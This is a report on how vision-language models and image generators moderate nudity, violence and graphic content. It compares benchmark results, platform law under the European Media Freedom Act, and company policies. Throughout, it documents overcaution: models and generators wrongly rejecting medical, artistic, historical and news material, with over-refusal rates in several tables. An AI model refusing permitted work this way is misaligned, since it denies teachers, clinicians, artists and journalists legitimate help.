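In the invented example, a vision-language model used the captions to allow the lecturer's photograph and remove the advertiser's. Real models often fail at this kind of task. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same picture and text with different purposes and audiences. The best model got every version of a case right only 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for trained experts. Other tests show that vision-language models moderate ordinary Bluesky posts much better than Bluesky's own system does. Both findings can be true because the verdict on most ordinary posts doesn't depend on purpose.

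### Breaking a policy into small rules

Lu and colleagues split the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries into 93 small rules. Of these, 37 are content rules, which concern what the picture or text contains, such as an open wound. Another 24 are context rules, which concern the setting or audience, such as a service for children. The remaining 32 are justification rules, which concern purpose, such as teaching or condemning violence.

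The researchers also recorded 92 relations between these rules.

| Relation | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 31 | One rule cancels the usual effect of another | A ban on showing sexual violence doesn't apply to a post that condemns it |
| Threshold | 24 | One rule changes how strictly another applies | An injury that adults may see is too graphic for children |
| Gating | 13 | One rule applies only if another is met | A violent picture is banned if the post celebrates the violence |
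| Independent | 24 | Both rules matter, and neither affects the other | A post breaks one rule on drug sales and another on nudity |

In 30 of the 31 overrides, a justification rule cancels a content rule. Purpose therefore mostly works as an exception in these policies, and a model that can't follow overrides can't make exceptions for medicine or news.

The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each a picture with some text. The picture and text are enough for a verdict in 918 cases, and the other 1,248 are underdetermined. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice, and experts settled any disagreement. Experts checked only a sample of 300 cases where all four labels agreed, so the labels may favour models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

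In one test, models had to identify which rules a case triggers. LlavaGuard, the guard model trained on rewritten policies, had the highest F1 on content rules, 83.7 out of 100, but scored 35.9 on justification rules. Experts counted a justification rule as triggered only if the picture or text contained an explicit sign of purpose, so the evidence was available to the models. Gemini 3.1's score fell much less, from 82.5 to 69.7, which shows that a model can be good at recognising harmful content without being this bad at recognising purpose.

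Another test gave models only a policy and its rules and asked how the rules were related. Gemini 3.1 did best, with a macro-F1 of 64.8, compared with 86.7 for the experts. LlavaGuard scored 4.7 and failed completely on overrides. This result is less worrying than its score on justification rules, because its developers didn't build it to analyse policy documents, and a moderation system has to apply exceptions correctly but doesn't need to name the type of relation between rules.

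### The same case with a new purpose

The key test used underdetermined cases, in which the picture and text alone do not settle whether a post complies with the policy. The researchers told each model whether the audience was general or made up of children, and whether the purpose was medical, educational, public safety or none of these, then asked whether the post complied. They repeated the question for the same picture and text with a different audience or purpose. A model passed a case only if it got every version right.

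| Model | Content rules (F1) | Justification rules (F1) | Every version right | Acceptable versions allowed | Forbidden versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.9 | 61.8 | 35.4% | 39.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 67.4 | 34.7% | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7 | 54.5 | 30.0% | 59.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 82.5 | 69.7 | 28.5% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 83.7 | 35.9 | 13.8% | 48.2% | 51.4% |
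| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 41.7 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 99.9% |

If a case has two versions with opposite correct verdicts, tossing a coin for each gets both right 25% of the time. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 barely beat that. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.1% and 71.4% on the individual versions, so it would have got both right about 45% of the time if its errors on the two were unrelated. It did so less often, which suggests that it often gave both versions the same verdict despite their different purposes.

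Qwen3-VL-8B came first mainly because it rejected so many cases. It wrongly rejected about 60% of the acceptable versions, compared with 37% for Claude. A museum or clinic would therefore probably prefer Claude, despite its slightly lower score. The gap between their scores is also too small to mean much. For every model except LlavaGuard, the nudity results are consistent with a test of only 70 cases, so one case would change a score by 1.4 percentage points.

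The 35.4% is an average of very different results. Qwen3-VL-8B got every version right in 52.9% of the nudity cases, 32.4% of those about dangerous behaviour and 20.8% of those about graphic injuries. No model exceeded 31.2% on graphic injuries.

The benchmark shows almost nothing about how models treat clinical photographs. Only 37 of its 2,194 versions have a medical purpose, and five of those concern nudity. Models from the three leading companies scored between 43% and 54% on medical versions, but each score averages the three policy areas equally, so the five nudity examples account for a third of it.

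The test was easier than real moderation in one way, because the researchers stated each picture's purpose as fact, while a platform usually has to infer it from a caption or an account. But the models could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant". They couldn't put a picture behind a warning screen or restrict it to adults, as real policies often require.

### Reading the picture and the words together

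*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) examines how models combine a picture with text. The Apple team collected 8,187 pairs, each a real photograph with something a user might say to an AI assistant. People rated the photograph alone, the text alone and the two together as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a history lesson.

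When the photograph and the text were both unsafe, models were right about 90% of the time. When each was harmless but the pair was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55% for the five models compared in detail. One such pair is a photograph of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the weakest models did worse than guessing.

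The usual problem with a medical or news photograph is that the picture looks alarming but the words make it acceptable. Palaskar and colleagues tested this combination and found that models tended to be too strict whenever either the image or the text looked unsafe. The models also treated educational material about historical events much like harmful content.

In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model judged the photograph and the text correctly on their own but made a mistake when combining them. In the other 66%, it misjudged at least one of the two, so better recognition would probably help as well. The removals that Meta reversed in 2026 had a similar mix of causes. Several came from misreading a wound, and others from missing the picture's purpose.

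Asking the models to consider the photograph, then the text, then the two together helped the weaker ones. GPT-4o's F1 on the three-way rating rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5's fell slightly, from 65.3 to 64.3. Changing the general instructions had a much larger effect, but it resembled moving a classifier's threshold, because it reduced one kind of mistake and increased another. When told to be helpful instead of harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 10.4% of borderline requests, down from 62.4%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 90.8% to 53.9%.

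### Taking account of the poster

Models use some kinds of context well. Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models a hate-speech policy and simulated posts that varied in their slurs, the user's apparent identity and other details. The larger models' judgments came close to those of 1,854 human participants.

An earlier version of the audit, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, examined only GPT-4o. GPT-4o's judgements, like the participants', reflected that members of a marginalised group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves. The model made finer distinctions when both the picture and the text indicated who was speaking.

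Sensitivity to identity can also turn into bias. Davidson found that demographic biases persisted, particularly in smaller models, and that some models reacted strongly to visual signs of identity. Instructions could make the models more sensitive to context but couldn't eliminate their reactions to identity. If the poster's identity is irrelevant under a platform's rules, instructing a model to ignore it may not be enough.

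The audit covers hate speech, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o can distinguish a clinical nude from a pornographic one. It may also be weak evidence of the threshold at which a model removes a post. In a companion experiment with the same number of participants, people saw two posts and chose the one more likely to break the policy. If the audit used the same method, it shows that models and people rank posts similarly, but a model could rank every post correctly and still remove far too many.

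### Noticing that context is missing

To test whether models recognise when they need to know a post's purpose, Lu and colleagues asked them whether each case was decidable or underdetermined. The best model, the small Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 64.5 macro-F1, compared with 88.9 for the experts.

The models failed in opposite ways. Gemini 3.1 recognised only 4% to 13% of the underdetermined cases, depending on the policy area, so it would usually have given a verdict without the necessary information, and a platform that relied on it would make confident mistakes. InternVL3.5-8B recognised at least 87% of these cases, but it also flagged more than half of the decidable ones as needing more context, so a platform that used it would send reviewers many posts that didn't need review.

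Giving the models the list of small rules and relations helped little. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. Advice on how to reason through the policy changed scores by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. Every version of this test already included the policy text, so the list only organised the same policy better. The experiment wasn't repeated on the key test, so it remains unknown whether explicit rules would help a model change its verdict when the purpose changes.

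For cases in which the picture, the text and the pair all lack enough information, the paper lists accuracies of 10.6% for GPT-5.4 and 7.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures look worse than they are. The paper doesn't define accuracy here, but it can't simply be the share of answers that are correct. Claude's accuracy is only 8.2% on cases in which the picture and the text are each sufficient, although it recognised more than three-quarters of the decidable cases in the main test. A case probably counts as correct only if the model is right about it three times, given the picture alone, the text alone and both together.

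The length of a model's reasoning might be a better sign that a person should look at a case. In the companion experiment, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared people's decision times with the length of the reasoning produced by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer and all three models produced longer reasoning.

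Davidson suggests that unusually long reasoning could mark posts for human review. But when a model's reasoning was one standard deviation longer, people took only about one second longer to decide, against a median of 11.2 seconds. Long reasoning also shows only that a choice is difficult, and a model that hasn't noticed a missing caption may decide quickly and be wrong.

### Ordinary posts on Bluesky

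The results for everyday moderation are better. Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from 4,000 Bluesky posts. A quarter were chosen at random, and another quarter already had a warning label from Bluesky. The rest were unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and charities. Two members of the team judged each post, and a third settled disagreements.

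On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had a higher F1 than Bluesky's own system (0.60 against 0.22) but lower precision (0.55 against 1.00). That seems a reasonable trade when a flag leads only to a label, but much less so when it leads to removal. GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31, so more than two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

When the Bluesky models received only a short definition of each label, they flagged many more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rules gave the models information they had lacked, such as which injuries count as graphic. This is consistent with the small gains in RuleSafe-VL, where the models already had the policy.

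*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gave models examples of Bluesky's earlier decisions. For Gemini, the examples worked about as well as detailed rules, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much. The paper also tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Similar past decisions generally improved Jev's verdicts, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling good posts from bad ones. The study replaced the pictures in ModerationBench with written descriptions, so its results don't show whether past decisions help a model interpret an image.

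F1 hides what happened to acceptable posts that looked suspicious. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Type of post | People judged unsafe | Gemini 3.5's F1 | Acceptable posts that Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organisations | 0% | not applicable | 0% |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 1–2% |
| Unlabelled but similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 0.83 | about 11% |
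| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 0.92 | about two-thirds |

Gemini's F1 was highest on the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, but a program that flagged every one of those posts would have almost the same F1, 0.91. When Bluesky had labelled an acceptable post by mistake, Gemini usually flagged it too. Artists and clinics whose pictures resemble violations are more likely to have posts like the ones in this group than like the random ones.

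Given the full policy, Gemini, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 flagged none of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations. But these were easy posts. The sample excluded every post that Bluesky had labelled, which probably removed the most graphic news photographs and any nudes that Bluesky had noticed, and the human judges also found nothing unsafe in the posts that remained.

Purpose also matters less in this test because a good purpose usually doesn't exempt a Bluesky post from a label. The score counts only whether a model called a post safe or unsafe, so a model that labels a museum nude "porn" scores the same as one that labels it "nudity".

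Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 often disagreed about whether an image was pornographic. Qwen3.5 tended to choose "porn" when Gemma 4 chose "sexual" or "figurative", the label for sexual cartoons and art. Two researchers preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89% of the "sexual" disagreements and 62% of the "figurative" ones, although the researchers often disagreed with each other. A wrong "porn" label could lose an illustrator most of their audience, and F1 doesn't measure that loss.

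General models did better than guard models. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts when given Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from, scored 0.44. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 4.5% of the posts from verified organisations, compared with 2.0% for Llama 4. Together with LlavaGuard's results, this suggests that training a model to recognise harm can make it worse at following someone else's policy. Training on matched pairs of policies, as in PolicyShiftGuard, may avoid the problem.

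### Why both results can be true

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts and the verdict on 100 of them depends on purpose. Its old system gets 35 of those 100 right, and 9,400 of the other 9,900. A new model gets the same 35 right, and 9,700 of the others. Overall accuracy rises from 94.35% to 97.35%, but accuracy stays at 35% for the posts that depend on purpose, so teachers, doctors and reporters see no improvement in those cases.

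The two benchmarks also compared models against different baselines. One used Bluesky's system, which was easy to beat because it missed most of the violations among the random posts. RuleSafe-VL used experts, who did better than the best model in every direct comparison.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| RuleSafe-VL: give a verdict once purpose and audience are known (macro-F1) | 91.5 | 67.1 |
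| RuleSafe-VL: get every version of a case right | 84.2% | 35.4% |
| RuleSafe-VL: recognise whether a verdict is possible (macro-F1) | 88.9 | 64.5 |
| VLSU: separate safe from unsafe pairs (F1) | 91.0 | 74.6 |

Neither test measured reviewers working through a platform's queue, who might score closer to the models than the people tested did. The human scores in RuleSafe-VL come from two trained experts who judged 450 cases. In VLSU, each person's rating was compared with a majority that included it, which raises the human score somewhat. Even the experts got at least one version wrong in about one in six cases, so sending a post to a person doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

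### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to all of their models in these tests. The key test covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while ModerationBench used the newer GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. VLSU covered older models, the newest of which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first version of Davidson's audit examined GPT-4o, which is now several generations behind.

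Scores can change greatly between model generations. In VLSU, F1 for classifying content as safe or unsafe rose from 54.1 for GPT-4o to 74.6 for GPT-5. On the key test of purpose and audience, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got every version right in 6.0% of cases, while its similarly sized successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 35.4%. The older model had rejected almost everything, so the newer one improved largely by allowing more of the acceptable posts.

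Current models may therefore do considerably better than 35.4%. A platform that wants to use one for medical or news pictures should first run the key test on that model, with many more clinical photographs, and count wrongly rejected posts separately from wrongly allowed ones.

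## What should a system do with a stated purpose it cannot check?

A model that follows a stated purpose perfectly can still reach the wrong verdict, because the statement may be false. If writing "educational" is enough to keep an otherwise forbidden picture online, people with other aims have a reason to write it, and the word becomes weaker evidence that the picture is meant to teach. Meta gave a similar reason for not relying on the words "breast cancer" in nude pictures.

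### How false claims affect honest posters

Suppose a platform bans nudity except for teaching, and users claim that 1,000 nude posts are educational. At first, 50 of the claims are false. Later, when more people know about the exception, 500 of 1,000 are false. Reviewers have time to check 200 randomly chosen posts, and they judge the purpose correctly 90% of the time.

| Policy | 50 false claims | 500 false claims |
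|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 50 misses | 500 misses |
| Reject every claim | 950 wrongful removals | 500 wrongful removals |
| Check 200, accept the rest | 41 misses, 19 wrongful removals | 410 misses, 10 wrongful removals |

With 50 false claims, checking produces 60 errors, ten more than accepting everything. The reviewers are right 90% of the time, while 95% of the claims are true. With 500 false claims, checking produces 420 errors, compared with 500 from accepting everything.

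If a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold formula given earlier favours removing unchecked posts once more than 25% of the claims are false. Whether an anatomy lecturer's post stayed up would then depend on how often other people's claims were false.

Random checks also help a platform find out how common false claims are. If q is the share of claims that are false, reviewers reject a share of

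0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

so q = (share rejected − 0.1) ÷ 0.8. In the first situation they would reject about 28 of the 200 posts, or 14%, which gives the correct q of 5%. An estimate from 200 posts could easily be wrong by six percentage points, but that is accurate enough to distinguish 5% from 50%.

Penalties can discourage false claims, but they also fall on honest people. The reviewers catch 18% of false claims (20% checked × 90% correct), so a penalty has to be more than about 4.6 times what a dishonest poster gains from a post that stays up. The reviewers also wrongly reject 2% of honest posts. If their mistakes are independent, a lecturer who posts once a week has about a 65% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year, so a platform that closed accounts after one failed check would soon lose many of its regular teachers.

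### What could make a claim more believable?

A platform could trust recognised institutions. The judge in the Kinsey case thought officials could deal with sham institutes by checking whether an institution was genuine, and one such check can cover thousands of posts. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 claims come from universities, hospitals and museums, and only 3 of those 300 are false. In the second situation, 497 of the other 700 claims are false. If the platform trusts the institutions and rejects everyone else, it accepts 3 false claims and rejects 203 true ones. That makes 206 errors, about half as many as checking 200 posts at random.

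But all 203 wrongful removals affect people outside institutions, such as independent artists, private tutors and citizen journalists who filmed an attack on their phones. If reviewers used their 200 checks on these people's posts, they would save about 52 of the 203 legitimate posts and let through about 14 more violations.

Judging the whole account gives people without an institution another way to show their purpose. It would have helped Scott Allsop, whose Nazi clips were a small part of a large history collection. But this approach fails for new accounts and for people who post about a subject only once, such as a patient who shows her mastectomy scars but otherwise posts holiday pictures, or a citizen journalist who had never posted news before a bomb fell nearby.

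Requiring an explanation inside the post avoids this problem, because even a new user can supply one. Captions are easy to copy, but some kinds of context make a post more useful regardless of why somebody added them. Unlike the word "educational", labels on an anatomical photograph teach viewers the names of the parts, even if the poster was insincere. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the post works as a lesson, which is easier than judging what the poster intended. This requirement wrongly excludes witnesses who post in a hurry, people who write in a language the system handles poorly, artists who prefer not to explain their work, and history teachers who post archive film without narration.

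Limiting the audience doesn't require the platform to know whether a claim is true. With the costs from the earlier warning-screen example, and q again as the share of false claims, the average harm per post is:

- 3q if the platform accepts every claim
- 1 − q if it rejects every claim
- 0.2(1 − q) + q, or 0.2 + 0.8q, if it puts every post behind a screen

With these invented figures, screening is the best of the three options when between about 9% and 44% of the claims are false. Accepting the claims is better below that range, and rejecting them is better above it. If the platform also limits the posts to adults, it wrongly excludes some teenagers, including those looking for advice about puberty or a breast lump.

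The platform could ask the poster for more information before it decides. A lecturer can name a course in a few seconds, but providing proof can be a much greater burden. A patient might have to disclose medical records to justify a photograph of her own body, and a citizen journalist who proved where and when he filmed a massacre could be in danger if the authorities obtained his answer. Asking for proof can therefore exclude honest people who have good reasons to stay private. The system also has to detect when it needs to ask, which Gemini 3.1 did in at most 13% of the cases that lacked context.

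Human review takes time and doesn't always add information. At three minutes each, 1,000 claims would take 50 hours to review, and a reviewer who sees only the picture and the word "educational" can't verify the claim either. If the platform hides a witness's video until it is reviewed, the video may lose most of its value, but leaving unreviewed videos up gives false claimants an audience. The choice should depend on the potential harm. A platform can usually leave up a clinical photograph of an adult until somebody reviews it, but must hide a suspected picture of child abuse immediately.

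### The European Media Freedom Act

European Union law now requires one form of trust in institutions. Since 8 August 2025, Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024, has given media organisations extra protection on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Platforms have repeatedly removed journalism under their own rules. Facebook and Instagram removed a 2021 post by the German television programme *Monitor* about a terrorist attack in Hanau without giving the programme any further information, according to a broadcasters' lobbying brochure cited in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026).

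To get the protection, an organisation must give its contact details and declare to the platform that it:

- is a media provider and meets the law's disclosure requirements, for instance on ownership
- is editorially independent of EU and foreign governments, political parties, and bodies that foreign governments control or finance
- answers to a national regulator or follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council
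- doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control

Freelancers can qualify, but the law excludes material that users upload unless uploading it is a normally paid professional activity. A passer-by who films an air strike therefore gets no protection, however valuable the footage is. An independent reporter must also answer to a regulator or belong to a self-regulation system, which may be difficult in countries where these are poorly developed.

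The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) recommend a form with tick boxes. An organisation may attach evidence, but a platform shouldn't reject a declaration for lacking it. If the platform can't tell whether a regulator or press council covers the organisation, it has to ask that body. Platforms must publish the declarations, and fact-checkers and other groups can report doubtful ones. Making a declaration is therefore easy, and people who already know the organisation do some of the checking.

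Before a platform removes an organisation's post or reduces its reach under the platform's own rules, it must give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. The platform then makes the final decision. It must also prioritise the organisation's complaints and, if it repeatedly restricts the organisation's content without good grounds, discuss the problem on request. These requirements don't override a rule against nudity or violence, so an organisation that lies about its status gains little more than a day's delay and an explanation. A tick-box form seems reasonable for such a small benefit, but it would be a poor way to grant permanent permission to post forbidden pictures.

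A platform doesn't have to give notice when it is complying with EU duties to protect minors, reduce systemic risks or act against illegal content. Labels and age checks don't require notice either, because they don't count as restrictions on visibility. These exceptions could matter a great deal for pictures, because a platform can describe many rules on nudity and graphic violence as measures to protect children.

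Suppose a Danish newspaper that has declared its status and a private user both post the 1972 napalm photograph, and a platform wants to remove both copies. Article 18 would give the newspaper 24 hours to argue that the picture is important, unless the platform relied on its duty to protect minors. It would give the user no advance notice, even if the user had the same purpose. The notice period is meant to prevent removals like Facebook's deletion of *Aftenposten*'s copy in 2016.

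### The first year

Platforms applied the law slowly and unevenly. *Lost and found* (Bergmann, 2026), written in March for the European Broadcasting Union, an association of broadcasters, reported that many media organisations couldn't find the declaration forms. Meta let an organisation declare all its accounts at once, while YouTube required a separate declaration for each. TikTok required a Word document by email, and Snapchat had not yet created a process. These differences matter most to small newsrooms, which have fewer staff to handle them.

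In September 2026 Bergmann told Pitz that platforms were still removing journalism and quietly reducing its reach, often without the required notice, and that TikTok was a particular problem. TikTok denied this. The European Federation of Journalists also thought platforms weren't complying. Bergmann named no specific cases. Pitz asked the federation, the broadcaster ZDF and two German media associations for an example of a platform deleting content from a registered organisation, but none could give one.

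The lack of examples is weak evidence that platforms aren't reducing posts' reach, because that is difficult to prove from outside the company. Deletions are much easier to notice, so if platforms were often deleting registered organisations' posts, somebody should have been able to name a case after a year. But slow registration could also explain the lack of cases, because the protection covers only organisations that have submitted a declaration. The law requires platforms to publish yearly figures on restrictions and rejected declarations. Pitz reports that the first figures are out but give an incomplete picture.

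The law has critics on both sides. While legislators were negotiating it, Wikimedia, EFF and other groups called the special status an attack on freedom of expression and warned that manipulative organisations might obtain it. German newspaper publishers wanted stronger protection that would let platforms block only illegal journalism. European media associations later argued that regulators or press councils should make the final decision.

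Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026), in *Institutionalising platform dependence*, argue that the law could strengthen platforms' power over journalism because it leaves important procedures to the platforms. The first year somewhat supports this argument, since the platforms designed the forms, decide whose declarations to accept and make the final decision on each post.

van Drunen, Helberger and Fahy (2023), in *The platform-media relationship in the European Media Freedom Act*, had warned about the proposed law that a special position on platforms might change the media's role in ways that work against media freedom. An analysis of the proposal on Verfassungsblog (2023) discussed the media's dependence on regulators. If a government controls the regulator, a newspaper's status could depend on officials it criticises. The final law reduces this risk by letting a newspaper rely on a press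 council instead, provided that its country has a credible one.

### Judging the speaker or the post

Lawyers have long debated whether the media should have more rights than other speakers. In *Media freedom in the age of online platforms*, Koltay (2024) distinguishes media freedom, which carries additional rights, from freedom of expression. A platform faces a similar choice when it decides whether to treat a news organisation's war photograph better than a bystander's.

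The main advantage of judging the speaker is that a platform can do it in advance, without the pressure of a breaking story. It also works for posts that contain no sign of their purpose, such as a history teacher's unnarrated film. But the speaker's status doesn't settle whether a particular picture is acceptable. Categories of speaker also go out of date. Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists?* criticizes the EU's Digital Fairness Act for defining an influencer only as someone who sells, which poorly describes people who report the news on YouTube or TikTok.

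Judging the post holds an unknown photographer and a famous agency to the same standard, and it considers the picture that might cause harm. But it takes much more work, and current models are bad at it. A reasonable compromise is to let the speaker's status affect the procedure, for example by giving a known hospital or newsroom notice before a removal, but to base the verdict on the post itself. Ordinary users would still need a quick way to explain a picture, or institutions would in practice get better verdicts as well as a better procedure.

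The proof a platform demands should also depend on whom a false claim could hurt. If somebody falsely calls a clinical photograph of a consenting adult educational, the main harm is that some viewers see nudity they didn't want to see, and a warning screen prevents most of that. A false claim about an intimate photograph can also hurt the person in it, so the platform should ask for proof of consent.

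## How do image generators and AI assistants handle these requests?

A platform that moderates a post can examine the finished picture, and usually a caption and the account that posted it. A company that runs an image generator often has to decide before the picture exists. Its main evidence of the picture's purpose is the user's request, and users can lie about that purpose as easily in a request as in a caption.

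The company also can't control how people use the picture afterwards. If a lecturer asks for an anatomical drawing of a breast, someone else could later use it to advertise pornography. The lecturer might also have trouble posting it, because Meta removes most AI-generated nudes from Facebook and Instagram. The company can therefore be right to let its generator make a picture that a platform's rules forbid.

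### Three checks on one request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes checks at three points. A language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the generator. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and can stop the process there. The second model also examines any generated picture before the user sees it.

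Each check can block a legitimate request for a different reason, as in these hypothetical cases:

| Check | Anatomy diagram | Classical nude | Historical war scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | It names the genitals | It contains the word "nude" | It describes a massacre |
| Uploaded picture | A clinical photograph to trace | A photograph of a museum's painting | An archive photograph of a corpse |
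| Finished picture | It looks like a photograph, not a diagram | Nipples are visible | The wounds are too realistic |

The last check can also block a request because of something the user didn't ask for. For *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3. One asked for two gay men kissing and got nudity, while the straight couples came out clothed. On a service that blocks nude outputs, the first request could fail because of nudity the generator had added. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message that gives the stage of a block as "output" and the category as "sexual". The message identifies the check that blocked the picture but doesn't explain what was wrong with it, and the user never sees the picture.

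Mistakes add up across the checks. If each of the three wrongly blocked 5% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would block about 14%. In practice the checks probably make mistakes on many of the same requests, so the total would be lower.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a similar effect for an earlier generator. With checks on prompts and outputs only, the system refused 5.9% of the requests that its policy allowed. When the chat model could also refuse, that rose to 14.4%, while the share of outputs that broke the policy fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. The tests came from conversations in which people were trying to get around the safeguards, so ordinary users probably met fewer refusals.

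The 2026 card gives no comparable figure, because OpenAI tested only prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The main version of the generator blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 16.3% of the violent ones. It produced an acceptable picture for another 83.1% of the violent prompts. A history teacher who asks for a battlefield might likewise get a less graphic scene than the real one, and a count of refusals would not include that.

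### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content, any sexualisation of people under 18, exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent material, and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They don't ban nudity or gore as such. They name no exception for medicine, art, history or teaching, but an anatomy diagram for adults doesn't need one if no rule forbids it. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, though its example is national security work, not medicine or art.

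OpenAI's Model Spec, a separate document, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision on 12 February 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sexual content involving minors was the only content the revision prohibited in every context. Models could produce erotica and gore where the context was appropriate, which left the model to judge the purpose. OpenAI has since revised the document again. The changes listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention erotica or gore.

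These rules are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. Its 2024 rules for image generation listed even non-explicit nudity as a forbidden subject, along with public and personal health. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (March 2025), the company's head of model behaviour described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm.

The rules on real people have been stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), last updated that July, prohibited users from editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent. Read literally, that rule would stop a teacher from repairing scratches on an archive photograph of people who died long ago. The likeness rule of November 2026 is narrower and would allow the repair, since removing scratches doesn't make a picture less authentic.

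A teacher and a pupil who make the same request may also get different answers, because OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

Google's 2024 generative AI policy explicitly prohibits sexual, violent and hateful content but doesn't address political content, according to a survey of company policies in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The survey records only what each company prohibits, so it can't show whether Google makes exceptions for a medical diagram or a painted nude.

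### Refusals in 2024

The earliest audit here was done when the filters were much cruder. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) gave 161 prompts about people to five generators: three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Bing. The generators blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts.

All five refused every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a variant of it, including a request for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Stability AI's models were stricter than its published rules, which mentioned only explicit nudity. They sometimes produced nude figures in new versions of famous paintings, which suggests the filter reacted to the word and not to the kind of picture requested.

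Health and history prompts also failed. Four of the five generators refused to show a breastfeeding baby, and none produced a correct picture of a person giving birth. DALL-E 3 refused portraits of a Nazi official and a Red Army official, which a history teacher might want. All five generators accepted a request for a mafia boss. Each generator had only one attempt at each prompt, so some of these results could be due to chance, but chance could not explain refusals across the whole category of nudes.

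### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators from 2023 and 2024 and compared their refusals of harmless and harmful prompts. They used a language model to write harmless prompts that sounded risky, then kept the ones that another model often refused.

| Generator | Harmless sexual-category prompts refused | Harmful sexual prompts refused | Harmless violence-category prompts refused |
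|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% | 32.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 62% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 34% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 34% | 98.5% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.5% | 16.5% | 1.5% |

The team selected prompts that were likely to be refused, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused. They are more useful for comparing generators. Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless sexual-category prompts as the developer version of DALL-E 3, but only 1.5 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Generators that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, but Google could apparently have avoided many of Imagen's wrongful refusals without letting many more harmful prompts through.

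The team also had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts before they reached the generator, as OpenAI already did with DALL-E. Refusals in the sexual category fell, but only about two-thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so an artist whose rewritten prompt is accepted may still not get the picture they wanted.

Newer generators vary just as much. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (September 2026), a test of stereotypes, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Google's model failed on 44% of the prompts about race and refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts. One of these, about Bangladesh's social environment toward women, could easily come from a social studies lesson.

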